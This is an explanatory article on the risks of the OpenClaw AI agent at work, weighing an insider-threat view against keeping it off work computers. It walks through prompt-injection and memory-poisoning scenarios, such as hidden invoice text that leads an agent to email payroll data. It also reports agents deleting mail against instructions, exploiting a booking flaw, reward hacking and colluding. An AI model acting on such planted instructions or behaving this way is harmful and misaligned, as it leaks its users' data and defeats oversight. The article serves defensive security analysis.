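# OpenClaw Agents in Organizations: Trusted Co-worker or Insider Threat

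## What OpenClaw can reach at work, and what security teams mean by an insider

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools, often without a prompt for each step. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It can sort an inbox, move appointments, search the web, edit files and run other programs. An office chatbot can draft an email for a person to decide whether to send, but OpenClaw can send it because it holds the user's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and login tokens that prove identity to a system.

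The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, complained about the trademark, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later. In mid-February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a new non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. At the start of March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) put the count above 330,000 by May. Starring a project takes one click, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people run the software. Version 2.0 followed on August 30, 2026, with quicker setup, a redesigned interface and cloud sessions that several people can share, though reviewers criticized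 its security settings.

### From a message to an action

In a hypothetical case, a finance analyst at a mid-sized company installs OpenClaw on her work laptop under her normal login and keeps the default settings. She connects it to her work email and calendar, the company's Slack, and Telegram on her phone. She also stays logged in to the accounting system in a browser that the agent can control. On the train, she sends the agent a Telegram message asking it to check the new supplier invoices against the company's purchase orders and tell her which ones don't match.

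The message goes first to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes this as a single long-running process on the laptop that holds the connections to all the chat services. The desktop app, the command line, the web control page, and any paired phones or computers also connect to it. Paired devices can add functions such as a camera, screen recording or location. By default, the gateway accepts control connections only from the machine it runs on.

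The agent loop, the cycle that turns a message into actions and a reply, then starts by assembling context. The language model usually runs on the servers of an outside company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the model has only the information that the software includes in each call. OpenClaw therefore sends the model provider one long text containing its standing instructions, the descriptions of any installed skills (add-ons that teach it a task), its stored notes, the conversation so far and the new message. This text can include parts of the user's files and emails, even when no attacker is involved. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), guidance on OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists this as a separate risk because sensitive data can reach the provider without the user noticing.

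The model then returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular settings, such as opening an attachment or running a command. OpenClaw, not the model, executes the call on the laptop, then adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Matching a morning's invoices might take dozens of these rounds. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the software checks each call's arguments against the tool's schema before executing it. This check catches a number where a file name belongs, but it doesn't test whether the analyst would want that file opened. A plugin can block calls at this point, but somebody has to install and configure one.

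When the run ends, the software saves the transcript, and the agent can write down what it should remember. According to the OpenClaw documentation, memory consists of text files in a folder on the user's disk: one for stable preferences, one for lasting facts and decisions, and dated daily notes. The first two files are loaded into the context at the start of later sessions. If the analyst mentions once that invoices from a certain supplier always arrive late, the agent may write that down and still be using it three months later.

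She likes the result and tells the agent to do the same thing every weekday at seven. The scheduler, described in OpenClaw's *Automations*, stores the job and starts the agent at that time without a message from her. It can send the output to a chat or another web service, or not send it anywhere. The agent now reads the company's incoming mail and acts on it while she is asleep or on the train.

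### Why the agent has its user's rights

Desktop operating systems mostly decide what a program may access based on the account that started it. The analyst's spreadsheet program runs with her rights and could read every document that she can. This is rarely a concern because she chooses which files it opens. OpenClaw also runs with the user's rights, but a language model chooses the files. Unless the user turns on the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact, the agent can open anything the user can. IMDA points out that this includes the keys, tokens and session data that OpenClaw stores for its own use, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets those as well.

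OpenClaw reaches online services through access tokens. The analyst logs in to her mail once, and OpenClaw keeps a token that stands for that login. The mail server accepts the token from any program that presents it, and messages the agent sends go out under her name. Some services issue narrower tokens that, for example, allow reading but not sending, though many users will not look for them.

Her rights also limit what the agent can do. If she has no access to the legal department's folder, neither does the agent, and if the payment system requires a second person to approve a transfer, the agent's transfers need that approval too. These limits depend on who installs OpenClaw. A system administrator who runs it under an administrator account gives it privileged access, meaning rights that reach across an organization's systems. IMDA advises against giving OpenClaw this kind of access.

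The default settings add few other restrictions. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that, for a single trusted operator, commands run on the host machine without approval prompts, which is intended as a convenience. It also states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it. Suppose the analyst adds her agent to the finance team's Slack channel so that colleagues can ask it about invoices. IMDA warns that in shared channels OpenClaw may take instructions from any participant, which here could include a temp or an outside contractor. The agent would carry out those instructions with the analyst's rights.

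The developers say this openly. They support one gateway for one person, or for a team whose members trust each other, and tell everyone else to run separate gateways. Assuming that users trust each other is sensible for a personal assistant at home, but companies have access rights because their staff trust each other only up to a point.

The relevant principle is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Matching invoices to purchase orders takes one mail folder, one spreadsheet and a way to report back, but the analyst's agent can reach everything she uses at work. Security professionals recommended least privilege long before anyone had an AI agent, and IMDA applies it to OpenClaw by recommending several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. However, broad access is what attracts people to OpenClaw. The security news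 site Krebs on Security (2026) observed in March that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

### Who counts as an insider

Security teams have long planned for harm from people who already have a login and a badge. *Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, vendors and repair workers. The insider threat is that such a person will use their access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm.

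Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division use almost the same definition in their guide to managing insider risk. They define an insider threat as the potential for an individual with authorized access to critical assets to use that access, maliciously or unintentionally, in a way that could hurt the organization. The guide draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. Its 22 recommended practices include least privilege and close monitoring of privileged users.

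So neither definition requires bad intent. Practitioners commonly sort insiders into three types, a division that Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust used in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) and that also appears in Security Magazine:

- A malicious insider intends harm. The analyst sells the quarterly forecast to a trader.
- A negligent insider causes harm by mistake. She mails the payroll file to the wrong address.
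- A compromised insider is one whose access an outsider has taken over. A criminal has her password and logs in as her.

CISA uses slightly different categories. It separates negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, from accidents, and it adds types for collusion with outsiders and for third parties such as vendors. It has no separate type for the compromised insider, and it counts an employee who clicks on a link without realizing the danger as an accident. The threefold version is more convenient for thinking about agents, since takeover by an outsider is one of the main fears about them.

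CISA defines an insider as a "person" and the CERT guide as an "individual", so neither definition literally covers an agent. Rex Booth, the chief information security officer of SailPoint, argued in the SecureWorld article that the category now includes machine accounts and AI agents working inside a company. SailPoint and BeyondTrust both sell software for managing identities and access, so they have a commercial interest in a wide definition, though that doesn't make it wrong. CISA has not adopted this wider definition. It revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on September 9, 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use by people to manipulate or deceive, and not its wider role in insider incidents.

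The analyst is certainly an insider. If her agent leaks the payroll file, her authorized access has unintentionally harmed the company, which fits both definitions whether or not the agent is also called an insider. Two of the three types also apply to the agent itself, without any theory of what goes on inside it, because software can do the wrong thing and an outsider can take control of it. The malicious type is harder to apply because it depends on intent.

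### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

To take over a human insider's access, an outsider typically steals a password or tricks the person into giving it up. With prompt injection, an outsider can use an agent's access without a password, by placing instructions in content the agent reads. The agent then follows them as if its user had given them. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarize a web page that contains hidden instructions to disclose what else is in the agent's context. If the agent complies, it is no longer working on the summary. Emails, documents and the output of other tools can also carry such instructions.

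This happens because the context assembly described above puts the analyst's request and the supplier's invoice into the same long text. The software can label one part as the user's words and another as the contents of a file, and model makers train their models to respect such labels. But this training is less reliable than a file permission, which the operating system enforces every time. The OpenClaw developers therefore advise deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then considering the model, which they assume someone can manipulate. They also close security reports that show only a successful prompt injection. To count as a vulnerability, an attack must also get past a policy, a login or the sandbox.

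An attacker can also spread the attack over time through memory poisoning, which means planting false or hostile instructions in the notes that the agent reuses in later sessions. IMDA gives an example with two notes that look harmless separately. The first is an instruction to gather all the relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the second is to export any such collection to an external backup. The next time somebody asks for a financial report, the agent sends the data outside the company.

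How much an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent can reach. Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Krebs on Security quotes his June 2025 warning that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over private data. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction and the outside channel delivers the private data to the attacker, so the theft fails if any of the three is missing.

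Willison's test doesn't depend on bugs, so a fully patched agent can fail it. The test covers only data theft, so an agent that can't send anything out could still obey a hidden instruction to delete a folder or change the bank details on a supplier's record.

### What the analyst's agent can read, change and send

With the default settings and the connections she made, the analyst's agent has roughly this reach:

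| Where | Read | Change | Send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop and shared drives | Budgets, forecasts, contracts, payroll extracts | Edit, overwrite or delete any file she can | Upload files or attach them to messages |
| Work email and calendar | Years of mail with suppliers, the bank and the auditors | Delete or refile mail, move meetings | Write to anyone in her name |
| Accounting system | Ledgers, supplier bank details | Whatever her role permits, such as entering invoices | Export reports |
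| Slack and Telegram | Every conversation she can see | Edit or remove her own messages | Post to colleagues and outside contacts |
| OpenClaw's own folder | Tokens, keys, transcripts, memory files | Rewrite its memory, add scheduled jobs | Pass credentials on |

The agent can also run commands, so the table understates things: any program the analyst could start, it can start.

All three parts of the trifecta are present. The payroll extracts and forecasts are private data. The invoices are untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can email the finance department a PDF. The agent can send data out through channels that include email, chat and the open web. Her setup is ordinary, and the job itself accounts for most of this combination, because it requires the agent to read mail from outside, compare it with internal records and report the result.

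Suppose one of the PDFs contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to find the latest payroll file and send it to a given address for verification. At seven the scheduler starts the agent. The agent opens the invoice, and the hidden instruction enters its context with the rest of the text. A good model may well ignore the instruction. If it doesn't, the agent's next two tool calls are a file search and an email, both part of its daily work. The mail server records a message from the analyst's account to an outside address, with an attachment she was authorized to open.

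## The case for treating an agent as a privileged insider

In that example, the mail server's record of the outgoing payroll file looks the same as it would if the analyst had sent the file on purpose or a thief had logged in with her password. Checking whether the account had permission to send the message doesn't help, because it did in all three cases. Companies already assume that any person with broad access could one day cause harm, so they limit the access, record how people use it and make sure they can withdraw it quickly. Several security firms and, since October 2026, the chief executive of Microsoft have argued that companies should treat AI agents the same way.

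### How the comparison reached OpenClaw

In November 2025, when OpenClaw was first released, Charlie Bell, then head of Microsoft's security business, warned in *Beware of double agents* that a company's own agents could end up serving someone else. His main worry was the "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. He traced this problem to the mixing of instructions and data, which also makes prompt injection possible.

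Bell's answer was containment and alignment, a pairing he took from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Containment means giving an agent only the access its role needs and monitoring everything it does. Alignment means choosing models and prompts that resist attempts to divert the agent from its purpose. Bell wanted every agent to have an ID and a named owner, much as employees have badges, and he wanted companies to keep out any agent they couldn't monitor. He also told them to treat AI as "a teammate, not a threat", which is compatible with the title because companies also issue badges to colleagues they trust and restrict their access.

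DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider risk, applied the insider comparison to OpenClaw in *OpenClaw and Unauthorized AI Agents* (February 5, 2026). The firm argued mainly that most company security tools can't distinguish OpenClaw's actions from its user's, because OpenClaw works through normal user accounts and familiar apps. Data loss prevention tools inspect files, laptop monitoring tools inspect running processes, and identity systems treat whatever a logged-in account does as a human decision. DTEX's investigators listed some patterns that might reveal an agent, such as sequences of clicks too fast for a person, copying between personal and company apps, and automation rules that change silently and outlast the session. They attributed the danger to broad access with very few guardrails, and did not think OpenClaw was inherently malicious.

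A month later the comparison reached a much wider readership. On March 8 Brian Krebs, a journalist who has long covered cybercrime, wrote on Krebs on Security that AI agents were shifting organizations' security priorities and blurring the lines between data and code, between "trusted co-worker and insider threat", and between expert hackers and novices. Prompt injection exploits the blurred line between data and code. As an example of the last, Krebs cited Amazon's account of an apparently low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries in five weeks. That attacker was an outsider, so the case has little bearing on how a company should treat its own agents.

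Krebs never defines the phrase about co-workers and insiders, but the people he quotes make its meaning fairly clear. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security firm DVULN and tests companies' defenses by attacking them with their permission, described what someone could do with an agent's credentials taken from a control page left open to the internet. The attacker could write to the owner's contacts as the owner, insert messages into ongoing conversations, and take data out through the agent's existing connections, and all of it would look like normal traffic. The attacker could also filter or rewrite what the owner sees.

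Roi Nisimi and Saurav Hiremath of the cloud security vendor Orca Security described a related danger inside the network. Breaking into one computer is often easier than getting from there to the important servers and databases. An agent may already have access to them, so an intruder could plant instructions in an overlooked field that the agent will read and have it fetch the data. Nisimi and Hiremath want companies to limit what they call AI fragility, or how easily someone can mislead an agent or use it for their own purposes.

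James Wilson, enterprise technology editor of the security news show Risky Business, was more concerned about how people install the software. He said far too many people run it on a personal device without isolating it in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) on a separate network with strict firewall rules. He would not be comfortable using such an agent without those precautions.

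In Krebs's article, the access and trust that make an agent a useful colleague also make it an insider threat, because they can be misused by an attacker or by mistake even if the agent never turns against its owner. Krebs also reported real incidents, including an agent that deleted email after its owner had told it to ask first, and an attack through the coding assistant Cline that installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without consent. But the scenarios that best fit the insider comparison, O'Reilly's and Orca's, were hypothetical accounts of what an attacker could do with an agent inside a company.

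The article also does not recommend an insider program for agents. It closes with O'Reilly's view that the economics make widespread adoption inevitable, whatever the security risks, and that the open question is whether defenses can adapt fast enough. If he is right, planning for agents inside the company is more realistic than hoping to keep them out. But his forecast is about companies in general, and any particular company can still refuse to adopt them.

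Two days after Krebs's article, a piece in Fortune (2026) warned that agents were outpacing governance built for human users and traditional software, and that few organizations were measuring their exposure. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Schuett's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026) drew attention to agents that hold legitimate credentials and improvise.

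### Nadella's argument

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, stated this view most fully in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 10, 2026). He notes that engineers can trace what a traditional program does to a specific path through its code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Yet companies are giving models their most sensitive data and letting them take critical actions. Nadella thinks a company stays responsible for those actions whatever assurances the model's maker has given.

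Nadella proposes treating every frontier model as an insider risk, whether its weights are public or secret, because anyone or anything powerful enough to be useful, once it can reach important systems, "can make mistakes or be compromised". This covers negligent and compromised insiders, and he says explicitly that models need not be malicious. Leaving malice out strengthens the argument, because people who think a language model has no intentions and people who fear it has bad ones can both accept that it makes errors and that outsiders can manipulate it. Nadella sets alignment aside and asks what a company should build in the meantime. He calls today's systems "Super Intelligence", but his argument doesn't require them to be superintelligent.

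Much of what Nadella recommends is familiar from managing powerful employees: establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries. He also says the controls must sit outside the model, a requirement with no close counterpart for people. He recommends two other safeguards but finds neither sufficient. He wants companies to insist on seeing the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but he doesn't think they can depend on it, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself reliably faithful. He also recommends having a second model check the first, but this isn't enough on its own because the second model is also opaque.

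The outer layer therefore has to be ordinary, predictable software. Nadella traces this to a security rule from the 1970s that whatever enforces a program's permissions has to be out of that program's reach. He would keep the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and passes on its requests) and the set of available actions separate from one another.

OpenClaw has part of this structure, since the gateway, not the model, executes tool calls. But by default the agent's commands run under the same laptop account that holds OpenClaw's own files, so the agent could edit files meant to restrain it or record what it did.

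Nadella sets out seven principles, and the analyst's agent falls short of nearly all of them:

| Principle | What Nadella asks for | The analyst's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model diversity | No important outcome depends on one model, and no model verifies its own work | One model matches the invoices and reports on the result |
| Observe everything | Every meaningful action leaves readable evidence that nobody can tamper with | OpenClaw saves a transcript in a folder that the agent can edit |
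| Verifiability | Continuous tests of the whole system, including failures and attacks | The analyst liked the first result |
| Independent controls | The organization itself determines what the model can reach and do | The agent has whatever rights her login has |
| Independent auditability | No model controls both its behavior and the evidence about it | The mail server keeps a separate log, but under her name |
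| Containment | The company assumes a compromised model, and an authorized person can stop it mid-task | There is no sandbox, and she is often away from the laptop |
| Incident disclosure | Those affected hear promptly, and the industry shares the lessons | Somebody would first have to notice |

The analyst could fix little of this alone, because most of the principles describe work for an IT department. Nadella is writing about models that companies deploy deliberately, while DTEX advises organizations to assume that OpenClaw will arrive through unsanctioned channels. A company has to find those agents before it can give them an identity, a log and an emergency brake.

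The essay drew attention outside the security industry, and Constantin (2026) reported responses from Suleyman and Elon Musk in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. In November, Nadella repeated the case at Commonwealth Bank in Sydney. According to Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, he said every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does.

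On October 19, Hayete Gallot, who by then led Microsoft's security business, made a stronger claim in a post titled *Securing the agentic insider*. *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* (Firoz, 2026) quotes her as writing that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them. Like Nadella, she denies that the models are inherently malicious. She argues that developers train them to attain results, which often leads to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. She also says developers don't optimize them for judgment or an organization's norms. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) adds that she expects some agents to reach their goals in ways nobody intended, including by colluding with other agents.

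Nadella's argument requires only that agents make errors or get taken over. Gallot adds that an agent can cause harm by pursuing its assigned task too single-mindedly, with no outsider involved. The closest human equivalent may be a salesperson who backdates contracts to meet a quarterly target. The salesperson isn't hostile to the company and may expect praise. This behavior is neither sabotage nor an accident, so it fits the usual types of insider poorly, and a company that prepared only for hidden instructions in invoices would miss it.

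### How well the comparison with people holds up

The comparison between an agent and an insider holds almost completely for access. An employee with a login is already past the organization's external defenses, and so is an agent that uses the login. Neely gives the example of a brilliant bank analyst who still doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because what someone is able to do and what they are authorized to do are separate decisions. In most AI deployments, he observes, a single click settles both. Something similar happened when the finance analyst connected her mailbox and her agent gained the power to send email as well as read it.

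Calling the agent "privileged" is also reasonable. The analyst isn't a system administrator, and a security team would not normally apply its strictest controls to her account. But in one unattended session, her agent can use everything her account can reach, and few people in a finance department use their own access that fully.

Colleagues and suppliers believe a message from the analyst's account because they know her, whether or not she wrote it. The analyst believes her agent's summary of the morning's invoices because checking every line would defeat the purpose of using an agent. As O'Reilly points out, someone who controls the agent can alter what its owner sees. They can therefore deceive the person best placed to notice that something is wrong.

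The third similarity is that harmful activity looks ordinary. Human insiders are hard to investigate because they use the company's own systems to open files they have a right to open. DTEX maps OpenClaw's behavior to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques, including "Valid Accounts", the use of genuine logins. A security team that already looks for misuse of genuine accounts is partly prepared for agents.

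The comparison with human insiders doesn't extend to motive. Insider-risk programs look for warning signs in a person's life, such as a grievance, heavy debts or a resignation letter followed by large downloads. An agent has no such history, so the useful warning signs are in the web pages and emails it has read, the skills its user has installed, the notes in its memory and the model it runs on. These are easier to inspect than an employee's state of mind, provided someone kept a record.

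An agent is also hard to deter because it lacks human motives. Many employees who could sell a forecast don't, partly because they would lose their jobs and might go to prison. Threatening punishment in the agent's instructions might change its output, but it provides much less assurance than a person's fear of a trial. Deterrence can still work on the people around the agent. If the analyst knows she will be held responsible for what it sends, she has a reason to connect fewer accounts. This is one practical argument for Bell's rule that every agent needs a named owner.

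Hiring and dismissal also differ. PECB's *The Insider You Never Hired* describes an agent as an employee whom nobody interviewed, trained or gave a contract, but who can read the finance folder. Removing an agent is quick in some ways, since there is no notice period and no resentment to manage. But deleting the program doesn't cancel its access. The mail server will keep accepting the agent's token until it expires or somebody revokes it. And if the analyst reinstalls OpenClaw with the same model and memory files, she gets roughly the same agent back, so deleting an agent is less final than dismissing an employee.

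Speed is probably the most important practical difference between an agent and a human insider. Access reviews and alert queues are based on the assumption that people need hours or days to do serious damage and stop working at night. An agent can search a shared drive and send out what it finds within minutes, at seven in the morning, before anyone has opened an alert. DTEX's list of warning signs suggests that this speed might also expose the agent, though one that handles a single email at a time would not stand out.

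Agents differ from employees in two other ways that affect what companies should do. First, many agents may run on the same model, so a hidden sentence that fools one may well fool the rest. A company with a thousand agents therefore can't count on most of them behaving sensibly, as it can with a thousand employees, who make mistakes independently. This is a good reason for Nadella's principle of model diversity. Second, a company can put an agent through the same staged attack hundreds of times, resetting it after each run, before giving it any real access, which no employer could do with a recruit.

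The comparison therefore supports only part of an insider-risk program. Limited rights, separate identities, records and a second person's approval all work without any assumption about what the insider thinks or wants. Background checks, attention to grievances and the threat of prosecution don't transfer to agents. All the inherited practices on Nadella's list are of the first kind.

### Objections to the insider label

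Some critics think the insider label directs attention to the wrong problem. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting describes how such access builds up. Administrators copy permissions from one employee to the next, people keep old rights when they change roles, and nobody reviews folders shared "temporarily". If the analyst's agent can open contracts from a department she left four years ago, the fault lies with whoever should have removed her access. Removing it would reduce the danger from her, from her agent and from a thief with her password, without requiring a new theory of insiders.

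That is good advice, and following it may be the cheapest improvement open to many companies, but it leaves out two things. First, Centric itself observes that old files used to stay buried because they took effort to find, and that agents remove this friction and can exploit old shortcuts at machine speed. This makes the same permission more dangerous than it was. Second, tidy permissions would not prevent some failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* describes a research agent that reads a malicious web page and passes the poisoned instructions to a trusted financial agent, which then discloses data. Each agent might have exactly the access its job requires. A finance analyst may well need payroll files, mail from suppliers and the ability to send email. She would not obey instructions written in white text in an invoice,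 but an agent with her access might, because its underlying model is prone to following instructions it finds in documents.

Another objection is about priorities. According to ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a September article in the trade publication CSO, organizations should worry less about AI that escapes containment and more about agents that exploit conventional software flaws. For example, an OpenClaw agent moved its owner up a gym's waiting list by exploiting a flaw in the booking system. Hundreds of millions of such insecure interfaces exist, so a company that spends its budget watching for rogue agents may leave unfixed the flaws that any agent is likely to find, even if its owner means well.

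The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) drew a similar lesson from the gym case in *AI Genie in the Wild*. He expects AIs to find and exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist. But for a company's own systems, this makes the insider view more persuasive. Internal software often has weak checks because its builders assumed that colleagues would not look for gaps, and an agent with a colleague's login might. The objection does succeed for other people's agents. The gym could not have limited the rights of a customer's agent or read its logs, and its only real defense was a booking system that checked who was canceling what. A company that deals with the public is in the same position, and managing its own agents as insiders will not fix the vulnerabilities in its website.

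A philosopher might object to the term "insider threat" because it ordinarily means someone who betrays an employer, and a program has no loyalty to betray. Bell's "double agents" makes this worse, because a double agent in espionage knows which side they are on. If a company blames a leak on software as a rogue insider, it may ask fewer questions about the manager who approved the software, the employee who connected it to the payroll folder, or the developers who chose the default settings.

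CISA and the CERT guide both count unintentional harm in their definitions, so the insider label doesn't require betrayal. Its main advocates don't use it to excuse anyone either. Nadella insists that a company can't outsource responsibility for what a model does on its behalf. Someone who dislikes the word could instead call the agent untrusted software with high privileges, and would end up with many of the same controls. But the insider comparison has one advantage, which is that work on insider risk starts from the fact that permitted actions, such as the email with the payroll file, can do harm. Ordinary software security is largely about stopping a program from doing what it has no permission to do.

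The last objection is that many of the people who warn about agents as insiders sell protection against them. DTEX's advisory ends with a description of the DTEX platform. On the day Gallot's post appeared, her colleague Abdo announced new Microsoft security products in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026), and Nadella presented them on X as his principle put into practice. By November 12, Microsoft was inviting customers to conference sessions on securing "agentic insiders at scale" (*Plan your Ignite agenda*, 2026). Microsoft also sells agents, so it profits from the adoption that creates the risk. Nadella's central demand, too, to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it, suits a company that sells systems for managing identity and access.

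This is a reason to doubt the claimed size of the threat more than the reasoning behind it. Neither DTEX's advisory nor Nadella's essay gives any figure for how often agents have harmed the organizations they work in. The reasoning has support from people with less to gain. Singapore's IMDA, a public body, and OpenClaw's own developers, who would presumably like more people to use it, both advise limiting where an agent can act. Some of the basic measures also take little effort: a separate account for the agent, fewer connected services, and a copy of its logs on a machine it can't reach.

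## The case for keeping OpenClaw off work computers

On February 19, 2026, security researchers at Microsoft argued that for most environments, the appropriate decision may be not to deploy OpenClaw. They described it as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and judged it unfit to run on a standard personal or work computer. A separate account, fewer connected services and a log on another machine are measures for companies that deploy it anyway.

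### Outside code and outside instructions in one loop

OpenClaw can be "untrusted code" without being malware, because its behavior depends on add-ons and text that arrive after an IT department approves it. The department can predict fairly well what a spreadsheet program will do next month, but it can predict much less about OpenClaw. Microsoft's researchers describe two supply chains for these add-ons and text. One delivers code as skills and extensions, and many of the skills come from a public registry called ClawHub. The other delivers instructions through the emails, web pages and other outside text that the agent reads.

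The agent processes skills and outside text in the same loop, with valid credentials, which Microsoft calls the core risk. Each supply chain also makes the other more dangerous. A hidden instruction in an email could lead the agent to download a hostile skill, and a hostile skill could rewrite the agent's stored instructions so that the attack survives into later sessions. Anything the agent then does in the mail or accounting system uses a genuine token. The researchers describe a full sequence from a poisoned skill to lasting control, but as a plausible scenario, not an actual attack.

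Microsoft concludes that a company should assume an agent that can browse the web and install extensions will eventually process something malicious, so it puts containment and recovery ahead of relying on prevention alone. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen within a year. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction that works on the agent. An agent that reads 100 emails on each of 250 working days reads 25,000 a year. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is then 1 − 0.9999^25,000, or about 92%. A better model lowers the rate per email, but a company with fifty such agents processes fifty times as many emails.

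Waiting for a patch doesn't solve prompt injection. Ross McKerchar, the chief information security officer of the security firm Sophos, compares it with SQL injection in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*. In that older attack, someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately. McKerchar points out that language models have no equivalent defense, and that it is unclear whether anyone can build one.

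### The minimum conditions for a trial

Microsoft's researchers accept that some organizations will have a legitimate reason to evaluate OpenClaw. For them, they set five conditions:

1. Run it on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer that nobody uses for daily work, and treat that machine as disposable.
2. Create accounts, tokens and datasets only for the agent, with no sensitive data, and replace the credentials regularly.
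3. Review the agent's saved instructions and memory for rules nobody remembers adding, newly trusted sources or changes in behavior.
4. Back up its state so that a rebuild is quick.
5. Reinstall it regularly, and immediately if it does anything odd.

The first two conditions limit what an attacker can get, and the other three limit how long the attacker can keep it. Backing up only OpenClaw's workspace folder leaves the credentials out, while backing up its whole directory includes them, which Microsoft warns against if someone may have stolen them. Backups can also preserve poisoned memory. If an attacker plants a false note on Monday and the backup runs on Tuesday, restoring that backup on Friday brings the note back. The company has to find the note in its memory review first or start again from an empty workspace.

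OpenClaw's own documentation gives advice similar to Microsoft's for an agent that a company team shares. It recommends running the agent on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, under its own operating-system user, with separate accounts and browser profiles and no personal logins. But the developers accept such an agent for real business use within a trusted team, whereas Microsoft would keep sensitive data away from it altogether.

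### Who else advised against it

The research firm Gartner had reached a similar verdict in late January. According to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026), Gartner called OpenClaw's security risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default". It was particularly worried about employees installing the agent without telling anyone, because of the keys and tokens stored on their computers. According to CSO Online's *What CISOs need to know about the OpenClaw security nightmare* (2026), Gartner advised companies to block OpenClaw downloads and traffic at once, replace any corporate credentials the agent had accessed, and prohibit unvetted skills. It also advised them to allow OpenClaw only in isolated virtual machines, away from live business systems, with throwaway credentials.

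Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, was blunter. He told CSO Online that "the answer has to be 'no'" because OpenClaw had no security model. He also said he was looking forward to trying it himself over the weekend, but an analyst experimenting at home isn't putting an employer's payroll files at risk. His claim that OpenClaw has no security model is too strong if taken literally. Its developers do publish one, but it assumes mutual trust, so it suits few large companies.

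McKerchar regards OpenClaw as an interesting research project that people can run "safely" (his quotation marks) only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data.

A leading OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow also warned on Discord, a chat service, that the software was "far too dangerous" for anyone who can't understand how to run a command line, the text window for typing instructions to a computer. International Business Times UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* reported the remark. Shadow had no competing product to sell, which makes the warning more persuasive than a vendor's. Shadow's standard would probably rule out the finance analyst and most of her colleagues.

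As a rule for companies, though, Shadow's test admits some people it should exclude. Software developers pass it easily, and Microsoft notes that self-hosted agents often run close to sensitive developer credentials. Even if a developer understands every command, their agent can still obey a hidden instruction. The test has also become easier to bypass. Security Boulevard reports that by February, Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud all offered one-click installation of OpenClaw. Version 2.0 later simplified setup further.

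### Insiders get a badge, and untrusted code stays outside

People who favor exclusion and people who favor the insider view fear much the same events, above all an outsider using an agent's valid login. They disagree about whether to let the agent in at all. Under the insider view, a company gives the agent some access and watches how it uses it. People who favor exclusion regard the agent as untrusted code, which a company shouldn't run in the first place. A competent IT department wouldn't run an unknown email attachment under a finance analyst's login, even with careful monitoring.

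Companies accept insider risk from employees because they can't operate without them, but few companies so far depend on OpenClaw. If a company keeps OpenClaw off work computers, whoever wants the agent has to justify it first, whereas treating it as an insider leaves the security team to detect misuse after granting it access.

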